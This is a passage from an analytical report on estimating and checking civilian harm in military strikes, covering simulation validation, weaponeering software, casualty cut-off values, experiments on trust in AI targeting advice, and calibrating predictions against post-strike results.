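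Test results can supply the values for the outer loop. If analysts checked 100 nominations and found five errors, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 percent, which gives 0.3 to 0.9 expected deaths. Without such a test, staff may be able to defend an upper and lower limit for the rate, but not probabilities for the values in between. It is then more honest to work backwards. In this example, expected deaths pass one when the error rate reaches 14 percent, so staff can ask whether they have evidence that the rate is lower. Treating every rate from 1 to 20 percent as equally likely would instead give an average of 0.81 expected deaths, based on almost no information.

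The contents of a depot also belong in the outer loop. Thorne describes a 2015 coalition air strike on a factory in Iraq where Islamic State made car bombs. The strike reportedly caused 70 civilian casualties, and investigators blamed the explosives stored inside. Planners can run the simulation with no stored explosive, with one tonne and with five tonnes, and report the results separately if they have no basis for judging how likely each amount is.

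A simulation can sample only the possibilities that someone has entered. If the list of alternatives for a flagged building contains only workshops, no run will hit a school. If one in fifty of the mistaken targets is a school where 150 people would die, the chance of hitting a school is only one in a thousand, but including that possibility raises the expected deaths from 0.49 to 0.63. Staff can add a catch-all entry for crowded civilian buildings, although the probability they give it will be largely a guess.

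### Verification, validation and accreditation

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.61* (2024) sets the current American policy on verification, validation and accreditation, which establish that a simulation is fit for use. The 2009 edition, which it replaced, already required verification and validation throughout a model's life, and accreditation for an intended use.

*Verification* means checking that the program does what its designers specified. For the invented strike, engineers could set the error rate to zero and check that the program returns 0.2 deaths, then set it to 100 percent and check that it returns 6. These checks catch programming mistakes but can't show whether 0.2 was a sensible number.

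AcqNotes' *Verification, Validation and Accreditation*, a reference page on American defence procurement, defines *validation* as determining how accurately a model and its data represent the real world for the intended uses. Engineers can validate many parts of a strike simulation separately, as they do with blast models. Even if every part is accurate, the whole simulation can still be wrong because connections between the parts are missing or mistaken.

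Checking the combined result takes far more evidence. In the invented case, the simulation predicts that twelve people die in 2.5 percent of strikes. If the true share were 5 percent, investigators would need reliable casualty counts from about 300 comparable strikes to have an 80 percent chance of noticing the difference, using the usual 5 percent limit on false alarms. By then engineers may have retrained the targeting model several times. Field data are indispensable for validation, but investigators will be able to detect errors in the predicted average number of deaths long before errors in the predicted frequency of rare disasters.

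*Accreditation* is the official certification that a simulation is acceptable for a particular purpose. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, requires the agency that accredits a model to set the criteria for accepting it and to base its decision on checks tailored to the specific use. *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), a separate manual, sets procedures for simulations that support operational and live-fire tests. Both documents concern the testing of military systems, but it is just as important to judge a strike simulation for its specific use.

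A simulation could be good enough to choose between two bombs but not to predict a death toll. If staff have counted only half the people who live near a depot, the casualty estimates for both bombs will be too low by the same factor. The safer bomb will usually still rank as safer, but nobody should use the program to promise that fewer than one civilian will die. Accrediting the program for weapon choice would also not establish that it handles misidentified targets correctly.

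### Weaponeering software

Planners already have software for the later steps of the simulation. Thorne describes an analyst choosing a warhead, guidance system, fuse and type of target, and a program then simulating hundreds or thousands of attacks to estimate the probable damage. A second program, DCiDE, uses the weapon's effects, nearby buildings and population densities to estimate the harm to civilians. If that estimate is too high, the analyst moves the aimpoint or tries another weapon. Thorne complains that analysts stop at the first plan that meets the requirements for both damage and civilian harm, even if a better one exists.

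The programs have become more integrated since he wrote. DOT&E's *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, a chapter of its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), describes DIEE, a software package that can determine a target's coordinates, select a weapon and estimate collateral damage. A recent release included the first version of the integrated weaponeering tool. The group's tools have more than 18,000 user accounts. In the 2025 fiscal year they supported over 500 strike packages, and the most visible operations, including American strikes in Yemen and Iran, used about 3,600 weapons.

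According to DOT&E, the underlying manuals provide data on the weapon's characteristics, the target's vulnerability and the accuracy of delivery. That list doesn't include the probability that the target has been misidentified. US Central Command told Defense Daily, a trade publication, that its method for estimating collateral damage is a process for trained analysts rather than an algorithm, and that programs such as DCiDE need direct input from them. If an analyst enters the wrong building type, the resulting estimate will be precise but will apply to a different type of building.

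The physics behind these tools has been well tested by experiment. NSWCDD (2021), a US Navy weapons laboratory, describes a test in which engineers set off a 500-pound bomb in the soil beneath a concrete-block building and recorded the flying debris. They use such tests, and detailed models run on a computer cluster, to improve the faster programs that planners use in the field. DOT&E reports that the same programme has since tested a munition buried under a two-storey structure. Another model, AJEM, predicts how vulnerable people and vehicles are to weapons. DSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, describes it as accredited and in use for weaponeering and collateral damage estimation.

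Michael Gallamore, the Navy programme's technical lead, said in 2021 that the fast programs' estimates were "very conservative" and almost ruled out some missions that would probably have been acceptable. That may well be true of blast and debris, but a cautious estimate of harm around a real target can still be too low for the strike as a whole. If the true figure for the neighbours in the invented case is 0.1 deaths instead of 0.2, the total for the strike is 0.395, nearly twice the cautious estimate. More accurate blast models could also allow strikes that the older estimates would have blocked, and those strikes would carry the same risk of misidentification.

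Some targets need a further model. Thorne mentions HPAC, which predicts how a toxic cloud would spread from a chemical plant or weapons store. Its results depend on the weather and on how much of each substance the site holds, which attackers often don't know.

### Mission simulators and learned approximations

Mission simulators cover the part of a strike before the weapon lands. The Joint Anti-Air Model simulates both sides of an air battle, and DOT&E reports that it is used daily at 370 sites. DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* says the Joint Simulation Environment made adequate testing of the F-35 fighter possible, because testers couldn't recreate dense enemy defences in the open air. Such simulators could estimate the chance that an aircraft reaches its release point and how long a change of route would delay it. According to the published descriptions, they model aircraft and the threats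 to them, so they wouldn't help estimate the effects on people on the ground.

Detailed simulations can be too slow to run the thousands of times each strike needs. To save time, engineers can run the simulation many times in advance and train a machine-learning model to approximate its results. In *PoKER*, Dantas, Costa and colleagues (2025) did this for a radar-guided air-to-air missile.

The researchers simulated 10 million launches with different altitudes, speeds, distances and evasive turns. Each run calculated how far the missile missed by, and a warhead model converted that distance into a probability of destroying the aircraft. The 10 million runs took about 40 days on their computer. At that rate, 10,000 runs for one strike would take nearly an hour, and a two-loop simulation with 10,000 runs for each of 100 outer values would take four days. The trained neural network processed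 its entire test set in under seven seconds.

The network's predictions differed from the calculated probabilities by 2.33 percentage points on average, compared with 5.04 and 11.52 for two other kinds of model. Another measure of the network's error, which gives large errors more weight, was 7.20 points. The gap suggests that a minority of errors were much larger than the average. Both measures would have roughly these values if, for example, nine in ten predictions were exact and the rest were off by about 22 points. Anyone using such a model in a strike simulation needs to know where the large errors occur, especially if they cluster near civilian buildings.

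The network's score measures how well it imitates the simulator, which could be wrong. Dantas and colleagues had independent experts judge whether the assumed evasive turns and reaction times looked plausible, a check known as *face validation*. They didn't compare the predictions with real launches, and they say further empirical validation is necessary. They also list simplifications, such as ignoring changes in the weather and wear on the missile. Their method could be very useful for speeding up blast and debris calculations. We can infer little from the missile results about a strike on a town, because the model contains no civilians and assumes the target's identity is known.

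### Proposals to use AI in the estimate

Thorne's proposal comes closest to the combined simulation. He suggests merging the weaponeering and collateral damage models into a single AI that would try hundreds of ways to attack the same target and rank them by their chances of military success and civilian casualties. He argues that this is feasible because the relevant variables are well known: the characteristics of the target, the weapon and the civilians. He also thinks targeting is similar enough to chess, which a program can learn from its rules alone, for the comparison to be useful.

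The comparison with chess fails at the first step of the simulation, because a chess program starts with the exact position of every piece, whereas targeting software may have misclassified a workshop as a depot. If the merged system treats the target's characteristics as known, it will find the best way to attack a building that might not be a lawful target.

Ranking hundreds of plans by estimated harm also tends to favour plans whose harm has been underestimated. If 100 plans would each cause 0.2 expected deaths, and the estimates typically miss by 0.05 in either direction, the lowest estimate will be about 0.07. The more plans a computer compares, the further the lowest estimate tends to fall below the true figure. Staff can reduce this bias by estimating the chosen plan's harm again with separate data. Thorne himself warns that better algorithms could lead decision-makers to treat a probability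 as a certainty.

Thorne also points to research that might improve the headcount. One project recorded over 100 million individual pedestrian paths through crowded train terminals in two years. Another used the cars visible in 50 million street photographs to predict income and other characteristics of American neighbourhoods. Both show that software can learn a lot about civilian life from images, but their data came from places at peace. People who are hiding or fleeing behave differently, and he acknowledges that the data would need updating as a war progressed.

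*Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) deals with attacks on an enemy's AI systems, not strikes directed by AI. Its model is an *ontology*, a formal vocabulary of concepts and relationships with rules for drawing conclusions. One rule calls for measures to reduce the harm when its probability is at least 75 percent and its severity is "severe". The paper demonstrates the model on one invented case, in which malware disables an enemy decision-support system that shares computing infrastructure with civilian hospitals. The probabilities have to come from another source, but an analyst could trace which inputs triggered a rule, and a strike simulation would benefit from a similar record.

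The same researchers simulate a proportionality assessment in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*. They represent a human planner and an AI assistant with equations for expertise, trust, workload and the authority given to the AI, then track these quantities over an hour of planning. The balance between military advantage and civilian harm stays slightly favourable for the first 30 minutes, then collapses as trust falls. All the starting values are invented, such as 0.50 for the planner's expertise and 0.40 for the AI's competence. The simulation shows how a team might behave under the chosen equations, but it cannot be used to predict how many people a strike would kill.

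### Components of a complete simulation

| Component | Output it must give | What is publicly known to exist | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target identity | A probability for each thing the target could be, in this place and at this time | Old accuracy figures for a few systems; methods for calibrating scores | Current error rates, and estimates of how common lawful targets are locally |
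| Changed conditions | The same probabilities in bad weather, under deception and after software updates | Pentagon test guidance; DARPA's tools for attacking and defending models | Failure rates for targeting systems in service |
| Weapon arrival and impact | The chance that the weapon arrives and works, and a spread of impact points | Mission simulators; delivery data in weaponeering software | Public error data for weapons that choose their own targets |
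| People present | A range for each building and hour, given what the building might be | Population tables; Palantir's search tools; DCiDE | Recent, tested counts of people indoors |
| Immediate harm | Each person's chance of death or injury | AJEM; DCiDE; blast and debris tests | Reliable inputs for stored explosives and damaged buildings |
| Later harm | Which services fail, for how long, and who suffers | Network and input-output models | Data on reserves and repairs, and a tested way to predict deaths |
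| Shared errors | How strongly mistakes in different strikes are correlated | Standard statistical methods | Published records that trace mistakes to a common model or database |
| Combined simulation | The probability of each outcome, with unknown inputs shown separately | DIEE, which joins weaponeering and collateral estimates; Thorne's proposal | A public tool that includes misidentification, with validation and accreditation for that use |

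## How the estimates inform a commander's decision

No public tool yet combines all of these estimates, but commanders must decide with the ones they get. An estimate matters only if it could change what they do. Besides approving or refusing a strike, a commander can change the weapon or the time, ask for another look at the target, refer the decision to a superior, or approve the strike on condition that it is cancelled if the facts change.

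In the invented strike, there is a 5 percent chance that the depot is really a workshop, where twelve people would die if anyone is working there. A smaller bomb would halve the danger to the neighbours but be just as deadly inside the workshop. At night the workshop would be occupied one time in ten instead of half the time, but the neighbours would be twice as likely to be at home. A second look would catch half of the wrong targets.

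| Choice | Expected civilian deaths | Chance of twelve deaths | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 0.49 | 2.5% | None in time |
| Use a smaller bomb | 0.40 | 2.5% | The depot may survive |
| Wait until night | 0.44 | 0.5% | Hours in which the enemy can empty the depot |
| Look again, then strike | 0.35 | 1.3% | Staff time and a shorter delay |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | The depot stays in use |

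Looking again gives the lowest average of the four plans that attack the depot, while waiting until night gives the lowest chance of a disaster. A commander who sees only the figure of 0.49 would not know that either plan exists.

People also make such choices without software. In 2010 Houston Cantwell, an American F-16 pilot, was escorting an Army convoy in Afghanistan when it came under fire from buildings in a town. The rules allowed him to bomb the buildings, but he told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he and his wingman held back because 500-pound bombs would also have destroyed nearby buildings, and the enemy fire did not seem to be hitting much. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and took out the firing positions. Cantwell could wait because he saw that the convoy was holding out and knew that better-suited help was close.

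Conditional approval needs the same kind of detail. The law already requires an attacker to call off a strike that turns out to be wrong, but someone has to be watching for signs that it is. A useful condition specifies who is watching, what event cancels the strike (a car entering the yard, for example) and the last moment the crew can divert the weapon.

### What to show the commander

IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, from an AI policy institute, imagines what an analyst might see: a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and a collateral damage estimate. A person still authorises the strike, but the software has by then framed the choice. The commander needs enough information to question that framing. For the invented strike, one page could hold it:

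| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Range | Probably no deaths; two deaths in about 1 case in 10; twelve deaths in 1 case in 40 |
| Uncertainty in the average | 0.26 to 0.72 expected deaths, depending on the software's error rate |
| Main assumptions | If the building isn't a depot, it is a workshop; little explosive is stored inside |
| Age of the data | Latest image: 50 minutes. Last check on the building's use: 14 months |
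| Untested conditions | Nobody has tested the software in dust, and the forecast is for dust after 15:00 |
| Expiry | 14:30, or earlier if a vehicle arrives |

The 14-month-old check is the entry most likely to change a careful commander's mind, and a single casualty figure would not show it. The expiry time should depend on which important fact will go out of date first. Here that is the weather, but in a busy street it would be the headcount.

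An American strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 shows what can happen when the commander lacks this information. Defense Daily recounts that a 500-pound bomb killed two snipers on the second floor of a building and set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there. More than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the records conflict on whether anyone had warned of a high risk to civilians. The general who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside and, according to the investigating officer, would have refused if he had. A note that nobody had watched the building for two days would have given him a reason to look again, although it would not have revealed the civilians.

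### What a second look is worth

If a second look halves the chance of a wrong target from 5 to 2.5 percent, the sum for the invented strike becomes

expected civilian deaths = 0.975 × 0.2 + 0.025 × 6 ≈ 0.35

instead of 0.49. Across 1,000 nominations, 50 are workshops and the second look catches 25 of them, which saves about 150 lives. If each look takes two hours of an analyst's time, that is 2,000 hours, or roughly 13 hours of work for each life saved.

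An analyst's review of a planned strike can save lives only if the analyst uses evidence that the software didn't use and the commander is willing to cancel the strike because of what the analyst finds.

A second look takes the analyst's time, and it may also wrongly reject real depots. If it rejects one in ten, 95 of the 950 depots stay in use. Delay can also lead to deaths. If ammunition from the depot kills one person a day on the commander's own side, and the strike would stop this, a delay of just under four hours can be expected to lose as many lives as the second look saves. The delay might also move the strike to a time when more neighbours are at home. An increase in expected deaths next door from 0.2 to 0.36 would cancel out the benefit of the second look.

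David Deptula, the retired general who helped run the air war over Afghanistan in 2001, has long complained about the harm that delay causes. Planners told him that approving a target in Syria in 2015 could take more than 45 days, partly because they could attack some targets only if they were certain that the strike would harm no civilians. He welcomes software that could speed up such approvals. But a 45-day delay is a poor guide to the harm a two-hour check would cause, and most of that delay had nothing to do with a shortage of analysts.

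His doubt that these tools would suit a war with China is harder to dismiss, because there would be so many targets. At 1,000 nominations a day, a two-hour check on each would occupy 250 analysts working eight-hour shifts. The Pentagon official who disagreed with him told the magazine that such a war would be a humanitarian disaster in any case, and that anything that made it "even a little bit less" of one deserved consideration. The Pentagon likewise says its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm suits a large war as well as counterterrorism.

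Staff can meet much of Deptula's objection by checking only the nominations where a mistake would kill the most people. Suppose a mistake would kill 26 people at one target in five and one person at each of the rest, which again averages six. Checking all 1,000 nominations would save 150 lives and take 2,000 hours. Checking only the fifth with the higher toll would save 130 lives and take 400 hours. Staff would need to know which targets belong in that fifth, and they would put a school listed as a barracks in the wrong group. But sorting targets roughly by neighbourhood and time of day would be far better than giving up on checks because there are too many targets.

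Commanders also have limited time. A commander who spends ten minutes on each decision can make 72 in a twelve-hour shift, so approving 1,000 strikes a day would take about 14 commanders. In practice, a force delegates most approvals to junior officers and needs a rule for which cases go to senior ones.

### Casualty cut-off values

For about fifteen years, the United States used a *casualty cut-off value*, the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needed higher approval. The cut-off was not a legal limit, so a strike below it could still be disproportionate and one above it could be lawful.

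Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, told Defense Daily that the civilian casualty cut-off grew out of a cancelled strike on 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan. An armed drone had found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, leaving a house in Kandahar. A lawyer at Central Command stopped the strike because the four people around him might have been civilians. Gersten, who led the drone cell, insists they were bodyguards. Omar drove away and was never caught. A few months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on limits in advance, so that a commander with a limit of six who saw four civilians could go ahead without a lawyer's objection. By this account, the cut-off was originally meant to permit strikes at least as much as to restrain them.

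The limit on non-combatant casualties was 30 during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. By 2011 the military had adopted the term "non-combatant casualty cut-off value". The value depended on the target, and was 30 for Osama bin Laden and usually zero for a low-level commander. For most of the Obama years it was zero for most targets, until the rules were relaxed at the end of 2016. The Pentagon dropped the values from its doctrine in 2018, and a spokesman said that it had not found them "to be either effective or useful".

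Gersten's experience supports the spokesman. During the campaign against Islamic State, he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15. Austin told him to use his own judgement "100 times out of 100". If a superior never refuses, referral mostly adds delay. However, Gersten may not have asked about weaker cases because he would have had to wake a four-star general, and his count would not include those cases.

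Human rights advocates wanted to keep the numerical cut-offs. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch called them a "forcing mechanism" for a conversation about how much civilian harm is acceptable. Chris Woods, who directed Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower cut-offs led to less civilian harm. That is plausible, but the effect of the rules is difficult to separate from the effect of the fighting. The rules were relaxed in the middle of the battle for Mosul, a crowded city where casualties would probably have risen under any rules.

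Israel's cut-offs in Gaza are known only from press investigations, which differ on both the number of civilians and the rank of the target. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* cites a New York Times investigation which found that the army raised its limit from 10 to 20 civilians per strike and allowed harm to more than 100 case by case. Air & Space Forces Magazine mentions a reported rise from one to 15 for each high-level Hamas operative, while officers who spoke to +972 Magazine gave a limit of 15 or 20 for a junior militant. All of these accounts describe limits far above the American limit of zero. If the headcount behind a strike is half the true number, a limit of 20 permits 40 deaths, and flat phone batteries could cause an error that large.

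Cut-offs have a further weakness when software picks the targets, because staff compare them with the collateral estimate, which for the invented strike is 0.2 deaths, and not with the full figure of 0.49. Even the full figure can mislead, because it is an average. A cut-off of one expected death would allow every plan in the first table, but it would also allow a strike with a 1 in 300 chance of killing 150 children in a school, which averages 0.5 deaths. A force that carried out 1,000 such strikes would hit about three schools on average.

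A second rule could cover these cases, such as referring any strike with more than a 1 percent chance of ten or more deaths. Of the four plans for attacking the depot, only the night strike would avoid referral. But staff can rarely defend an estimate as small as 1 percent. A rule based on facts is easier to apply and harder to game. For example, staff could refer any strike on a building whose use nobody has confirmed in the past month. Staff following this rule might have caught the outdated entry in Minab without having to estimate the probability that the building was a school.

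### Whether safer strikes lead to more strikes

Lower harm per strike doesn't guarantee lower harm overall. Suppose a force has 100 possible targets and rules out any strike expected to kill more than one civilian. Attacking 60 of the targets would cause 0.8 deaths each, and attacking the other 40 would cause 1.6 each. The force strikes the 60, and 48 civilians die. Then it acquires a bomb that halves the harm. All 100 targets now fall below the cut-off, and if the force strikes them all, 56 civilians die. The average falls from 0.8 to 0.56 deaths per strike, but the total rises. If the force had used the new bomb on only the original 60 targets, the total would have been 24.

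The 40 extra strikes might be lawful and might shorten the war, so the higher total does not prove wrongdoing. But it does mean the public can learn little about a campaign from a promise of fewer casualties per strike.

In the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026), the law professors Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett argue that AI is already widening the range of people and objects that armed forces treat as targets, which produces more targets but not necessarily more accurate targeting. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) calls this "mass precision". Dorsey and Moffett point to about 1,700 reported civilian deaths in Iran. Divided by the 13,000 targets that US forces hit, that is 0.13 deaths per target, and the true figure is lower because Israel was also bombing. A low average is therefore compatible with a large total, and with the Minab strike, which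 would account for about 9 percent of those deaths if the total includes it.

None of this establishes that AI caused the extra strikes. It could have done so only if a shortage of targets had limited the number of strikes. That may have been the case in Gaza, where The Washington Post found that Israel used AI tools to keep up the pace of strikes after exhausting a list of targets compiled over years. The Arab Reform Initiative writes that the tools produced in a month what had previously taken a year. The case of Iran is less clear, because Dorsey and Moffett cite a Central Command claim that it generated 1,000 targets an hour. If that is right, Central Command had far more targets than it could attack, and the number of aircraft and weapons set the limit. A proper test would compare how many strikes similar commanders approve from the same target list with and without the software, but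 nobody has published one.

### The dispute over numbers in proportionality

In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) accepts that AI tools can help to protect civilians, but warns that they may reduce proportionality from a legal and ethical judgement to a computation. Her later article, *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting quantification logic* (2026), traces this reliance on numbers back to the Vietnam War, when American officials scored the progress of thousands of villages using data that were often subjective or manipulated.

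She argues, roughly, that no formula can settle whether harm is "excessive", because proportionality compares expected harm with military advantage and the two have no common unit. But she says a number still looks objective, and people who see one early tend to stay close to it even after new information arrives, which psychologists call *anchoring*. A cut-off of 20, meant as a reason to ask a superior, can then start to feel like an acceptable amount of harm. She adds that staff who know they are below it may stop looking for ways to reduce the harm further, although the law requires them to do so before they assess proportionality. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) similarly argues that civilian protection gradually weakens when states treat probabilities as a substitute for legal assessment.

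Defenders of explicit estimates reply that a commander who approves a strike expects some level of harm, whether or not anyone writes it down. If the estimate is written, a lawyer or analyst can object that it uses the wrong hour or an old census. A written estimate can also allow lawful strikes that commanders would otherwise reject because of vague fears. Deptula argues that the zero cut-off against Islamic State went far beyond what the law requires and gave the group more time to commit atrocities, but he does not estimate how many people died because of the delay.

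Opinion on numerical limits does not divide neatly between soldiers and humanitarians. Holewinski and Woods defended the limits, while Gersten, who used them in combat, thinks it is a fallacy that a number can account for the confusion and split-second timing of war. He wants to leave proportionality to the commander's training. His view is close to Dorsey's, but he trusts commanders more than she trusts the systems around them.

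Dorsey's objections are convincing when applied to cut-offs and single figures, but less so when applied to a page like the one above. A commander who learns that the strike will probably kill nobody, but will kill twelve people if an unchecked assumption is wrong, has more to base a judgement on than one who is told that the risk is "low". Experiments are needed to find out whether commanders would use such a page well or simply look for the number.

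### Experiments on advice from software

Researchers look for two opposite mistakes, both of which can cause deaths. *Automation bias* is relying on software more than its accuracy justifies, and *algorithm aversion* is rejecting its advice when it should be followed. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

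The largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, July 2026), used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants were wary of the software's advice, especially when the expected collateral damage was high, but less wary when the software had features that explained its advice. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) published the researchers' account of what appears to be the same work. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. Giving them more detail removed the difference, and the researchers found no automation bias.

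That is reassuring about blind trust, but it is worrying that the source of the information changed the decision. Participants were also readier to approve when given more detail. That is good judgement if the detail was relevant, but if longer explanations simply sound more convincing, they would also make people readier to approve a wrong recommendation.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 young civilians from nine countries who had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier trials with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of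 the time and civilians 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure is probably much too high. The 236 cadets did five easy trials each, and 44 percent of trials came with AI advice, which makes about 520 easy trials with advice. The paper counts 516, so it seems to include trials in which the advice confirmed a cadet's correct first answer, where keeping that answer doesn't show aversion to the advice.

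The experiment also tested how people respond to a statement about reliability. The researchers told some participants that their adviser had undergone extensive testing and others that testing was still going on. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of trials in the first case and 4.6 percent in the second, while civilians changed theirs at almost the same rate in both (11.7 and 11.4 percent). The cadets' response to the warning is a good reason to list untested conditions for a commander. But the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the label was unrelated to actual accuracy, and an undeserved assurance would presumably have influenced the cadets just as much.

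*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports far more deference. In the first experiment, 135 people saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as showing enemies or civilians, and then had to recall the mark on one of them. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When it agreed, those who kept their answer became about 16 percent more confident, even though its agreement was random.

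The ability to check probably explains much of the difference from the cadets' results. In the easy aircraft trials, participants could compare the picture with a guide, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. Those who gave in had also been less confident at first, at 49 percent against 66 percent for those who held firm. A commander reading a summary of intelligence that someone else collected is in some ways closer to Holbrook's participants than to the cadets. However, the 58 percent shouldn't be applied to a headquarters, because the task was artificial, as Holbrook and colleagues stress, and it used a talking robot rather than a targeting display.

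Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, found that those who felt more positive about AI were more likely to trust its recommendation over a human analyst's. Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) found that trust in AI for strategic decisions among officers at two American war colleges depended on a mix of technical, operational and oversight considerations. The officers rated hypothetical systems, which is easier than overruling a real one under pressure.

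Better software may lead to more uncaught errors if it makes reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose software gets 10 percent of its nominations wrong and alert reviewers catch 80 percent of the mistakes, leaving 2 errors per 100 nominations. If an improved version gets only 4 percent wrong but the reviewers relax and catch only 40 percent of the mistakes, 2.4 errors per 100 nominations remain.

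None of these experiments measured how the pressure of a real campaign changes approval. Kahn and colleagues dispute the best-known claim about it, that Israeli officers had only seconds to approve Lavender's targets. They think those early reports were probably wrong and that the level of confidence commanders chose to accept mattered more. If they are right, raising the standard of evidence would have helped more than slowing officers down. Devitt (2022) worries that an organisation can put staff in positions where the software nudges them to comply, and that the public will still blame the staff when civilians die.

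In the aircraft and robot experiments, participants gave an answer before receiving any advice. As an easy precaution, a headquarters could do the same for a sample of strikes by having an officer record what the target seems to be, and roughly how many people are at risk, before seeing the software's label or the casualty estimate. That would reduce anchoring and let the headquarters count how often its officers changed their minds and in which direction.

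## Checking predictions against the results of real strikes

If an officer records an estimate before a strike, investigators can later compare it with the result. A single result is weak evidence of whether the estimate was right. If staff put the chance of civilian harm at 5 percent and a civilian dies, the estimate may have been wrong, or the strike may have been one of the five in a hundred where harm was expected. Investigators can tell error from bad luck only by comparing estimates with results over a long series of strikes, which requires someone to find out what each strike did.

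### What analysts look for afterwards

American forces call this work *combat assessment*. For the invented depot strike it would go roughly like this:

1. Analysts study video and new imagery to see where the bomb hit and how much of the building it destroyed.
2. They judge whether the depot can still issue ammunition and, once more intelligence has come in, whether the enemy's guns are short of shells.
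3. Weapons specialists compare the impact point, the fuse and the damage with what planners predicted.
4. In the *collateral damage assessment*, staff look for civilian casualties and for damage to the neighbours' house and other civilian objects.
5. Staff recommend whether to attack again.

A strike on the wrong building can pass much of this examination, because a workshop collapses as thoroughly as a depot. Sometimes the best clue is something that didn't happen. Suppose a hit sets off the contents of 60 percent of real depots and never those of a workshop. If nothing explodes, a 95 percent probability that the building was a depot drops to

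0.95 × 0.4 / (0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 1) = 88 percent

That is far from proof of a mistake, but it is a good reason to recheck other nominations from the same source.

Casualties are the hardest result to establish from the air. *Civilian Casualties*, a 2018 Just Security article co-written by Larry Lewis of CNA, notes that the military may have video of several people dying and not know about dozens more under the rubble. *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures*, an independent assessment, argues that studying past harm and preventing future harm belong together, because a force learns from its assessments how to reduce the risk next time. It notes that some people treat the study of past harm as secondary.

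### What to write down before the strike

| Written before the strike | Compared afterwards with | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the building is a depot, with the software's version and score | Evidence of what the building was | Overconfident identification |
| Weapon, aimpoint and fuse setting | Where the bomb hit and how it worked | Errors in delivery or location |
| People expected in each building at that hour | People who were there | A bad headcount |
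| Chance of any civilian harm, and a range of casualties | Deaths and injuries | Estimates that are too high, too low or too narrow |
| Date of each source | Newer evidence available that day | Reliance on outdated intelligence |
| What the software did, and what people changed | Results of similar strikes without the software | Harm that AI added or prevented |

Staff need to lock the recorded predictions before the weapon lands, or people will later remember having had more doubts than they did. The predictions also have to contain numbers, because nobody can say how many deaths would refute an estimate of "low risk".

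Sometimes planners make no new estimate before a strike. In documents described by Defense Daily, officers explained that planners had made none before the 2017 strike in Mosul because two snipers were threatening Iraqi troops within 65 metres of the building. Earlier observation had suggested that civilians were unlikely to be inside. Investigators could establish what the general had believed, but they had no figure from the time of the strike to compare with the death toll of more than 100.

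The people who write the estimate and the people who check it must also count the same things. According to New America's *How Many Strikes Has AFRICOM Declared in Somalia in 2025?*, US Africa Command counted three strikes on 20 February 2025, while its press release mentioned only "airstrikes". An outsider who recorded one strike would calculate a different rate of harm per strike. Both groups need the same definition of a civilian too. According to Duck of Minerva (2014), which summarises Lewis's study of drone casualties, people of unknown status should count as civilians, although official tallies often leave them out.

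### A calibration check on 400 strikes

Suppose staff gave each of 400 strikes a 5 percent chance of killing or injuring at least one civilian. If the estimates are calibrated, about 20 of the strikes should harm somebody. Chance alone would usually put the number between 12 and 28, because the standard deviation is

√(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.4

Investigators record 48 harmful strikes, or 12 percent. That is more than double the estimate and well outside the range that chance would explain. But they have probably missed some:

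true rate = recorded harmful strikes / (all strikes × share of harmful strikes found)

If they found half of the strikes that caused harm, the true rate is 48 / (400 × 0.5), or 24 percent. The same correction applies when the recorded rate matches the estimate. Had they recorded 20 such strikes, or 5 percent, the true rate would be 10 percent.

The share of harmful strikes that are recorded is usually a guess, but investigators can measure it by visiting a random sample of the sites with no recorded harm. If they visit 40 of the 352 such sites and find casualties at five, the full 352 probably include about 44 harmful strikes, which brings the total to 92, or 23 percent of all strikes. With only 40 visits, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 94. The sample has to be random because visiting only places where relatives have complained would exaggerate the number missed,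 and visiting only places that are easy to reach could bias it in either direction.

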